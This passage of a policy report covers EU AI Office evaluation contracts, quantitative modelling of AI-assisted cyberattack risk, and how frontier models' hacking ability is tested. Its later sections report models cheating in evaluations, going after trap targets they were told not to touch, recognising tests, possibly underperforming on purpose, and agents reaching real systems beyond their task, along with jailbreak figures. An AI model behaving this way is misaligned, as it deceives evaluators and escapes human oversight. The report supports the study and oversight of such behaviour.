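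The opposite mistake is more dangerous for a regulator. A provider that knows the tasks could train its model to refuse or fail them while leaving it able to do very similar ones. The model would look safe in the test but still be useful to an attacker.

Publishing the tests could also spread the dangerous knowledge that the regulator is trying to contain. A realistic hacking test can include a working method for exploiting a flaw in real software, and the answers to a test on biological weapons could help someone make one.

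However, outside researchers can't find errors in a secret test, so a badly designed one could stay in use for years. A provider accused of breaking the law will also want to know how the Commission reached its result. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, so it may have to reveal at least part of a test to defend a decision based on it.

Private tests can also leak when evaluators send the tasks to a model on the provider's own servers, because the provider could record them unless the Commission has had logging switched off. The contractors who wrote the tests know them too, so secrecy also depends on their discretion.

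Using public and private tests together avoids some of these problems. Outsiders can examine the public tests, and officials can check the results against the private ones. If a model solved most tasks in a public benchmark but few private tasks of similar difficulty, officials would have good reason to suspect that the public tasks were in its training data.

### The awards known by February 2026

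FAR.AI announced on 2 February 2026 that it would lead the consortium for lot 1. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* also lists three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN threats, and Equistamp for building the evaluations. The six organisations share a contract worth an estimated 600,000 euros a year.

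SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That experience should save the consortium some time. It may also make European and American results easier to compare, if the two governments allow it.

Technopolis Group, a policy research consultancy, announced its award four days after FAR.AI did. According to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), the project began with a meeting in January and will run until the end of 2028. The collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark, as well as academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it knows the rules well, though an outsider might have been readier to notice their weaknesses.

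These two awards only partly support SamuelK's complaint about standard consultants. A consultancy won the sociotechnical lot, but with specialist partners, and the CBRN lot went to a group of organisations that mostly specialise in AI safety.

### The missing winners and the late cyber award

The winners of lots 3 and 6 are not publicly known. For lot 4, FAR.AI said in February 2026 that it would do red-teaming as a subcontractor. It did not name the lead contractor, but the Commission had probably chosen one by then. Winners do not have to issue press releases, so a lot may have been awarded without one.

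Capgemini announced the cyber award on 5 November 2026, nine months after FAR.AI's announcement and more than fourteen months after the deadline for bids. No reason for the gap is public, and there is no evidence for possible causes such as a dispute over the bids, a longer security review or slow contract negotiations.

The delay may also be shorter than it looks. Capgemini did not say when the Commission chose the consortium or when work would begin, so the consortium could have started some time before the announcement. If it started only in November, the AI Office had its new enforcement powers for three months before these contractors began work on cyber risk. The CBRN team would by then have had about nine months to develop its scenarios and tests.

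## How the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks is modelled

The cyber contractors' first task is to agree on a risk model, scenarios and thresholds with the AI Office. The consortium's own method is not public, but researchers published several methods for this work in 2025 and 2026. The most detailed comes from SaferAI, which already works for the AI Office on another lot as a partner in the CBRN consortium. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's general procedure, which is meant for all four risks that signatories of the Code must examine. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that procedure to cyberattacks.

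Several companies test whether their AI models can find and exploit software flaws. The work is necessary because these test scores don't measure risk. According to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, few published risk models connect the results to the overall danger.

### Choosing an attacker and a target

SaferAI starts with a particular attacker, target and type of attack, because "AI makes cyberattacks worse" is too broad a claim to quantify usefully. It sorts attackers on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The lowest level is a hobbyist with a few days and up to $1,000, the middle level is a criminal group of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest level is the best units of the most capable states.

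Combining the categories gives 560 possible scenarios. The researchers dropped unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, along with near-duplicates and attacks in which AI would make little difference. They chose nine with advice from four cybersecurity experts. In one, an amateur diverts a company's invoice payments, and in another, a state unit steals missile designs. To show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger targets, the researchers included two pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in the size of the victim. One pair covers ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's data until it pays) on small and large firms, and the other covers sabotage of small and large electricity companies.

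The choice of scenarios limits which risks the model covers. The Code's definition of cyber offence concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so the AI Office may care more about an attack on the electricity company than about invoice fraud, even though fraud is far more common. SaferAI favours attacks that have happened before, which makes the numbers easier to estimate but can leave out new kinds of attack that only AI makes possible.

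### Dividing the attack into stages

One standard way to describe a cyberattack is as a chain of seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's aim. SaferAI uses another, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour under 14 objectives. SaferAI includes an objective in a scenario only if failing at it would end the attack.

If an attacker has to pass every stage, the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed any earlier ones. For example, a hypothetical ransomware attack might have three stages: entering a firm's network, gaining control of its important systems and locking the data before anyone intervenes. If the chances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

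If an attacker can try two independent ways to pass a stage, the attacker fails the stage only if both ways fail. If their chances of success are 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker passes with a probability of 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44.

Dividing an attack into more stages makes each stage narrower and easier to match with a test. But a detailed list will miss some of the routes a real attacker could take, and experts may each picture a different version of the attack. SaferAI keeps to broad stages for state attackers, whose methods are often unknown.

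The risk model also treats each stage as either a success or a failure. In a real attack, a group might get into a network but leave traces that later help the firm stop them. The model would count this as a full success at the first stage.

### Finding the stage that limits the attacker

In the invented attack, the last stage stops three out of four groups that reach it. An AI model that guaranteed success at this stage would raise the attack's overall chance of success from 5 to 20 percent, while one that guaranteed success at the first stage would raise it only to 10 percent. An AI model could therefore do very well on tests of breaking into networks and still add less to the risk than one that is only moderately good at the last stage.

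Google DeepMind identifies the phases that limit an attack by the time and money they require. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), ten of Google's offensive security experts assessed 13 major attacks since 2010, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. They estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security specialist of average skill would need for each phase without AI. Any phase that took at least 10 percent of an attack's resources counted as a bottleneck.

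Preparing the attack software and studying the target were the most common bottlenecks, taking on average about 36 and 19 percent of the resources respectively. These figures are rough because each attack had only one or two initial reviewers, and an attacker outside Google would have different skills and costs.

The most expensive stage of an attack may not be the one most likely to fail. Preparing the software, for example, might take months but nearly always work. An AI model that did it in a week would hardly change the chance that an attack succeeds, but a group could attack more often, and people who could never have afforded the work might start attacking. SaferAI counts such effects under the number of attackers and attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues show more directly where the savings would come from, which is probably more useful to someone deciding which tests to build.

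### Estimating what an AI model adds

Before estimating AI's effect, SaferAI estimates each factor without AI, using police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases. An outside expert then reviews the figures. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that he checked the figures carefully, but the original data are still incomplete because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks.

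There is even less data on what AI adds, so SaferAI asks experts. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists it approached agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware against a small firm. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two public hacking benchmarks. For each task, they asked how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to pass a given stage of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve.

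In the invented attack, the experts might estimate that the probability for the last stage stays at 0.25 with a model that can solve only the easiest task, and rises to 0.4 with one that can solve the middle task. When a new AI model comes out, officials can test it to find the hardest task it can solve, then look up the experts' estimate for that task. They don't have to gather the experts again for every release.

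Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. After a group discussion, the experts revise their figures separately. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator also relies on structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

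Completing one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and security. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert in each round. With an estimated 2 million euros for the whole cyber lot, the consortium could probably model a few scenarios this way, but it would struggle to keep dozens up to date.

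#### How far the experts disagreed

The nine experts agreed fairly well on probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 percent. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many new attackers AI would attract or how much damage each attack would do, and the gap widened as the test tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that value. Some experts tended to give wider uncertainty ranges where their best guess was further from the group's average. Others hardly did so, which suggests that they may have been overconfident or underconfident.

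For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security experts. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human experts'. But some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. The results for the eight scenarios are therefore much weaker evidence and may be too low.

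The link to benchmark scores is also weak. Neither benchmark measures how well an AI model can deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on deception. Once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, its scores no longer show which of them is more dangerous.

### Combining the estimates

To get from a single attack to a year's damage, SaferAI multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

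Suppose 100 criminal groups attempt the invented ransomware attack, and an AI model then helps them try more often and raises their chance of success at the last stage from 0.25 to 0.4. The overall chance that an attempt succeeds becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 |
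| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | €1 million | €1 million |
| Expected yearly harm | €50 million | €120 million |

The number of successful attacks rises from 50 to 120 a year. More attempts alone would raise the harm to 75 million euros, and a higher chance of success alone would raise it to 80 million. Together they add 70 million, more than the sum of their separate effects, because the extra attempts are also more likely to succeed.

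This result assumes that defences stay the same, that every group can use the AI model despite its safeguards, and that AI changes neither the number of groups nor the damage they do. The assumption of a fixed number of groups is perhaps the least plausible, because more profitable attacks should attract more criminals. Thirty new groups would raise the harm to 156 million euros. SaferAI does estimate changes in the number of attackers and in the damage, but it treats the four factors as independent.

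Single numbers also leave out the experts' uncertainty. If there could be 10 to 20 attempts, each with a 5 to 12 percent chance of success, the total could be anywhere from 50 to 240 million euros. SaferAI therefore has a computer draw a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiply the values, and repeat this many times with different experts to produce a range of possible losses. In the simulation based on human experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario, a few very high estimates pulled the average above three quarters of the outcomes.

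Murray and colleagues found that risk was higher with the AI models of autumn 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur invoice fraud. Risk appeared to fall for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the narrow ranges the experts gave. The researchers found no consistent sign that AI helps beginners more than professionals, or the reverse. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

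### Setting a threshold

A risk model estimates how much harm to expect, but how much is acceptable is a political choice. Suppose the AI Office tolerated at most 35 million euros of additional yearly harm from the invented attack. The AI model in the example adds 70 million, so the provider would have to halve this harm with safeguards or limit who can use the model. The Office could also turn its limit into a capability threshold by finding the hardest test task a model could solve before the estimated additional harm passed 35 million.

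*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the harm from AI by a factor that depends on how the provider releases the model. Ordinary public access through the provider's servers counts as 1. Access limited to vetted customers is below 1, and published weights can be above 1 because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. If vetting cut the factor to 0.2, the additional harm in the example would fall from 70 million to 14 million euros. However, there is little evidence on how well such restrictions work, and the paper's own values are illustrative.

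The Office would also have to decide what to compare a new model with. SaferAI's baseline is a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. A provider could argue that a competitor already sells an equally capable model, so its own release adds very little risk. This argument has some force for a single release, but if every provider could use it, total risk could keep rising without any company crossing a threshold.

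Companies' own thresholds vary so much that they offer the AI Office little guidance. Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm a model could cause, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, so Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could cross an OpenAI threshold and not Google's. They found no cyber threshold at all in Anthropic's policy of February 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives examples with numbers. Magic, which develops AI for writing software, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. An early OpenAI draft suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the company later removed this figure for unknown reasons.

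Laws in California and New York, another reference point, require companies to reduce the risk of catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a plausible range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. An extra billion would be undetectable in figures this uncertain, so a regulator could hardly rely on crime statistics to show that an AI model had crossed the billion-dollar threshold.

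Two risks with the same average loss can also differ greatly in their worst case. A 1 percent chance of losing 5 billion euros has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 50 million, yet a government would probably worry much more about the 5 billion. SaferAI acknowledges that its method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses and recommends modelling them separately. For attacks on power grids and hospitals, limiting the chance of a very large loss would probably make more sense than limiting the yearly average.

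### The objection that the figures are falsely precise

A figure such as 120 million euros comes from multiplying guesses, although it looks like a measurement. In the online discussion of SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader called Fabien argued that it would be better to ask experts directly how much damage a particular AI model is likely to do. They could then consider whatever they thought important, including things a fixed formula leaves out, such as criminals flocking to a profitable attack, firms improving their defences or governments stepping in. Fabien also thought that agreement on narrow questions could be misleading, because experts who agree about every stage but not about the total probably reject the way the organisers combined the stages.

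SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. If asked for an overall estimate, each expert may imagine a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. Some older studies also found that breaking a question down improves estimates, though the researchers were unsure whether this holds for their risk models. They accepted that the method's biggest weakness was probably its fixed picture of attackers and defenders. They hope to collect both overall and detailed estimates and use the overall ones to correct the detailed ones.

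They also pointed to nuclear safety. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the regulator rejected part of it in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor events contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures that had worried regulators most. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with that kind of event.

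The comparison supports the detailed method only up to a point because criminals, unlike reactors, look for new weaknesses when the old ones are fixed. Fabien is probably right that the totals deserve little trust for now. The breakdown into stages can still be useful to a regulator, because a provider that disputes the result has to say which number is wrong and why. The provider would have much less to dispute in a statement such as "the model significantly increases risk".

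Another advantage of numerical predictions is that they can be tested. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses barely change, the researchers know they have to revise the model. Explaining why the prediction failed would be harder, because AI models, criminals and defences all change at the same time.

### Counting what defenders gain

SaferAI leaves defenders' use of AI out of its calculations because it assumes that attackers will adopt AI faster. If that assumption is wrong, AI can lower the estimated harm instead of raising it. Suppose that firms in the invented example use the same AI model to repair their software, and the attackers' chance of getting in falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The overall chance of success then drops to 3.2 percent and the yearly harm to 48 million euros, slightly less than without AI.

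The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies must weigh these gains for defenders because many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders. That is reasonable, but a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to estimate the benefits generously.

The gains are hard to estimate even for someone with no such incentive. Finding a flaw helps only when someone fixes it and users install the fix. A large software company may do this within days, while a hospital with old equipment may need months. A release could therefore make the software company safer and the hospital less safe, and an average across all victims would hide this. Giving defenders the model first might help, but how much would depend on how quickly they could act.

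Crime statistics are not much help either, because an attack that a firm prevents usually leaves no loss to record. The estimate of 500 billion dollars a year also counts spending on defence as part of the cost of cybercrime. If firms bought AI tools that stopped more attacks, that figure could rise even if criminals stole less.

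## How models' hacking ability is tested, and the results up to December 2026

SaferAI's method uses test results to estimate harm, so its estimates can't be more reliable than the tests. Many of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government that has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Providers also test their own models, as do independent specialist firms such as Irregular, which evaluate providers' models.

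### Security puzzles

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag puzzle, which human hackers also use for training and sport. The tester hides a short text, the flag, in a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to find the weakness and retrieve the text. Scoring requires no judgement because the tester only checks whether the model returned the correct text.

AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, uses 18 puzzles for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for people with roughly one to three years in security, 19 for those with three to ten years and eight for those with more than ten.

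Older scores are mostly out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that success on the second-easiest level had risen from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent. No model could solve an expert puzzle before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time. Testers call a test saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest models. They usually respond by writing harder puzzles, but this takes experts a long time, and the new puzzles may soon be saturated too.

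A puzzle also tests one skill by itself, while a real attack can require dozens of steps on many machines. And a real attacker doesn't know in advance that there is something to find, but a puzzle is known to have a solution.

### Flaws in real software

Other tests use programs that people run in real life. In the easier version, the tester gives the model a published flaw and checks whether the model can turn it into a working attack. In the harder version, the model gets only the software and has to find a flaw that nobody has reported.

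Models tested on published flaws may have seen the answers in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Testing on recent flaws works well, but only for a short time, because the next model's training data may include them too.

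Unknown flaws can't leak in this way, but nobody knows what a full score would be. If the model finds nothing, it may be bad at hacking, or the software may be sound. Each success also leaves the tester knowing about an undisclosed flaw that attackers could exploit. When OpenAI published the results, it was still reporting its two discoveries to the software's maintainers.

### Simulated networks

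A cyber range is an imitation of an organisation's computer network that someone can attack without harming anyone. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps between the first foothold and control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

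Ranges show whether a model can keep to a plan for hours and recover from its mistakes, which puzzles hardly test. Testers can also count the steps each model completes, so they can rank models that don't finish. But a model that gets stuck at one step never attempts the later ones. When Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026, AISI warned that this did not show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network.

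The main weakness of these two ranges is that no staff watch or defend the network, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Good results therefore show that a model can attack a small, poorly protected network after someone has let it in, but not whether it could do the same to a well-defended company. AISI has responded by building harder ranges.

### Studies of people with and without a model

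In all these tests the model works alone, but many criminals would presumably direct it themselves. Uplift studies cover that case. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same practice network and amount of time, and let only one group use the model. Without random assignment, more skilled volunteers might choose the model, and the researchers would mistake their skill for the model's help.

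Small studies are rarely conclusive. If 4 of 20 people succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 people in each group and the same rates, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But finding 200 suitable volunteers and supervising them for days is expensive, and the provider may have released a stronger model by the time the results are ready. The choice of volunteers also matters because students and professional criminals probably gain very different things from the same model.

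Perhaps the biggest gap in the public evidence on hacking is how much models could help a human attacker. Even AISI's newest range test did not measure this (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

### Why the testers' effort matters

A model that succeeds in 10 percent of independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A test that allows only one attempt will therefore most likely end in failure, even though an attacker who can afford ten would probably get in. AISI put the cost of a full run on a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about $85, so ten runs would cost about $850.

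A model that succeeds one time in four would still fail all ten attempts about 6 percent of the time, so ten failures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they often aren't. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. A real company may also notice one attempt and fix the weakness before the next. Detection is less of an obstacle to a criminal who is willing to extort any company and can try a different one each time.

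Results also depend on the length of each attempt, which testers measure in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each tenfold increase in computing effort brought roughly the same gain in performance, and the researchers saw no sign of levelling off. If a tester stops a model at 10 million tokens, the score reflects that limit as well as the model's ability.

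The software around the model also affects the result, because it supplies the tools and keeps track of the work. A regulator therefore can't check whether a signatory has followed the Code's rule on drawing out a model's ability unless the signatory reports the number of attempts, the token limit and the tools along with the score.

### Attacks on the safeguards

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its ability, so they need separate red-teaming to find out how well the safeguards work. A request that defeats the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

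GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 percent. But if every try had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, ten tries would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI also runs software that screens for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a user who keeps trying may attract attention.

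A refusal rate also depends on which jailbreaks are tested. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A provider can block every known jailbreak and still be vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI therefore retests known jailbreaks on each new model and keeps looking for others.

### December 2026: a hardened network with no planted route

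AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, partly deals with the problem of undefended targets. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the model to find, and its security is stronger, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

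GPT-6.2 Astra managed this in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Even a hobbyist, who has up to $1,000 to spend in SaferAI's scheme, could afford a median run of either model.

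But the hobbyist could not buy these versions, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results don't reflect use with safeguards on.

The range was also easier to attack than a well-run company in some respects. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team or anyone else to respond to an intrusion. AISI turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range may have been harder than real life in other respects, because it lacked the employee mistakes and forgotten old equipment that tend to help attackers. According to Zorz, AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

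On balance, the test is strong evidence that the best models can get through a carefully built network on their own if nobody is watching it, but much weaker evidence that they can do so against alert defenders.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. It went from too hard to too easy within one generation of models, and the two Astra models now differ on it only in time and cost. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, since a model with a 90 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 attempts about 28 percent of the time. AISI expects to test other companies' models.

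### September 2026: OpenAI's assessment of Astra

Three months earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

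OpenAI based its decision partly on benchmarks and partly on the judgement of experts, who tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. These results are for a version meant for vetted defenders, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary product.

The definition contains no numbers, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many". Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives more detailed results from FrontierCyber, a test in which models pursue set goals against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither solved any challenge at the highest level, "elite".

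Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. There may have been too few challenges for the difference to mean much, or models may not find the same things difficult as people do. The second explanation would be a problem for thresholds based on human difficulty, because a model could pass a higher level without passing the one below it.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since a "Critical" rating meant more safeguards and a later release. It still gave the rating and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. According to Constantin, AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's judgement of both Astra models.

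### Spring 2026: Mythos Preview and the length of tasks

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes the method. Experts were timed completing more than a third of the security puzzles, and AISI used experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran each model on all the puzzles, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and calculated the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes.

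In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by almost three in a year. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which would multiply the time horizon by almost six in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

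The estimate is based on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Other researchers have found similar rates. The research organisation METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These studies aren't fully independent, because Lyptus borrowed METR's method, but together they suggest that the fast pace isn't specific to AISI's puzzles.

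The puzzles can barely measure the models' ability any more. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the figures understate what the models can do.

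In April, Mythos Preview, the model that prompted much of the political response later that spring, became the first to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. This is a problem for regulators, because a report on one version of a model may understate what the next version can do, even if both have the same name.

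Small numbers of attempts make comparisons between models uncertain. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's May results, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 in 10 from AISI's earlier report. Neither figure shows reliably how GPT-5.5 compares with the first version of Mythos Preview. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the range, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, which shows how much a model's results depend on the range used.

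Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote in late September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The safeguards may be working, criminals may be slow to adopt the models, or the attacks may not have come to light.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way the testers ruled out or didn't foresee, for example by finding an answer file that someone forgot to delete. The success counts towards the model's score even though a real target would have no such file.

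OpenAI tried to measure this tendency with traps. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, which the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better behaved, which may well be right, but a model that recognised the traps would produce the same result.

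Models can plausibly recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in a closed test environment and took steps to hide that the environment was AISI's. The agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model with this much information could do badly on purpose, a risk that signatories to the Code are meant to guard against.

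Testers can partly address these problems by making the environment more realistic, varying the conditions to see whether the model's behaviour changes, or reading the record of what it did instead of looking only at the score. AISI has published software for following an agent's work through long records, and has tested ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. Reading the records takes time, but it is probably the best protection against scores that are too high or too low, because the steps can show a lucky shortcut or a half-hearted attempt.

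The tests have also become a hazard. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. AISI found agents acting outside their task in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, and has since tightened the security of its test systems. The Capgemini consortium will need similar precautions, which will take up part of its modest budget.

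### Open weights and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Once a provider has published a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or ban users, and AISI points out that users can often easily reverse any training to refuse harmful requests. A good score in a safeguard test therefore gives very little reassurance about such a model, and the risk it poses depends almost entirely on what it can do.

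Before the Chinese AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it tried to reduce the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

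Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the filtered model still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. This is probably because hacking draws on general skill at programming and solving multi-step problems, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The 81 percent score is an average, so it is unclear whether the model lost the abilities that matter most to an attacker or ones that hardly matter.

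Users may be able to restore the filtered-out knowledge by training the model further on attack material. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, but would not necessarily hold up after further training. Filtering may be even harder for hacking, because much of the material that teaches hacking also teaches programmers how to write secure software.

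For a regulator, the important test therefore has to happen before the weights are public. It should cover both the model as released and a version that the testers have trained further and stripped of its safeguards, since a capable criminal would use such a version. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Outsiders thus had 12 days between the launch and the publication of the weights, which cannot be undone. That is much less than the 20 business days that the Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most tests.

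Tests of closed models can warn a regulator months before open-weight models reach the same hacking ability. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full range run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the test, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

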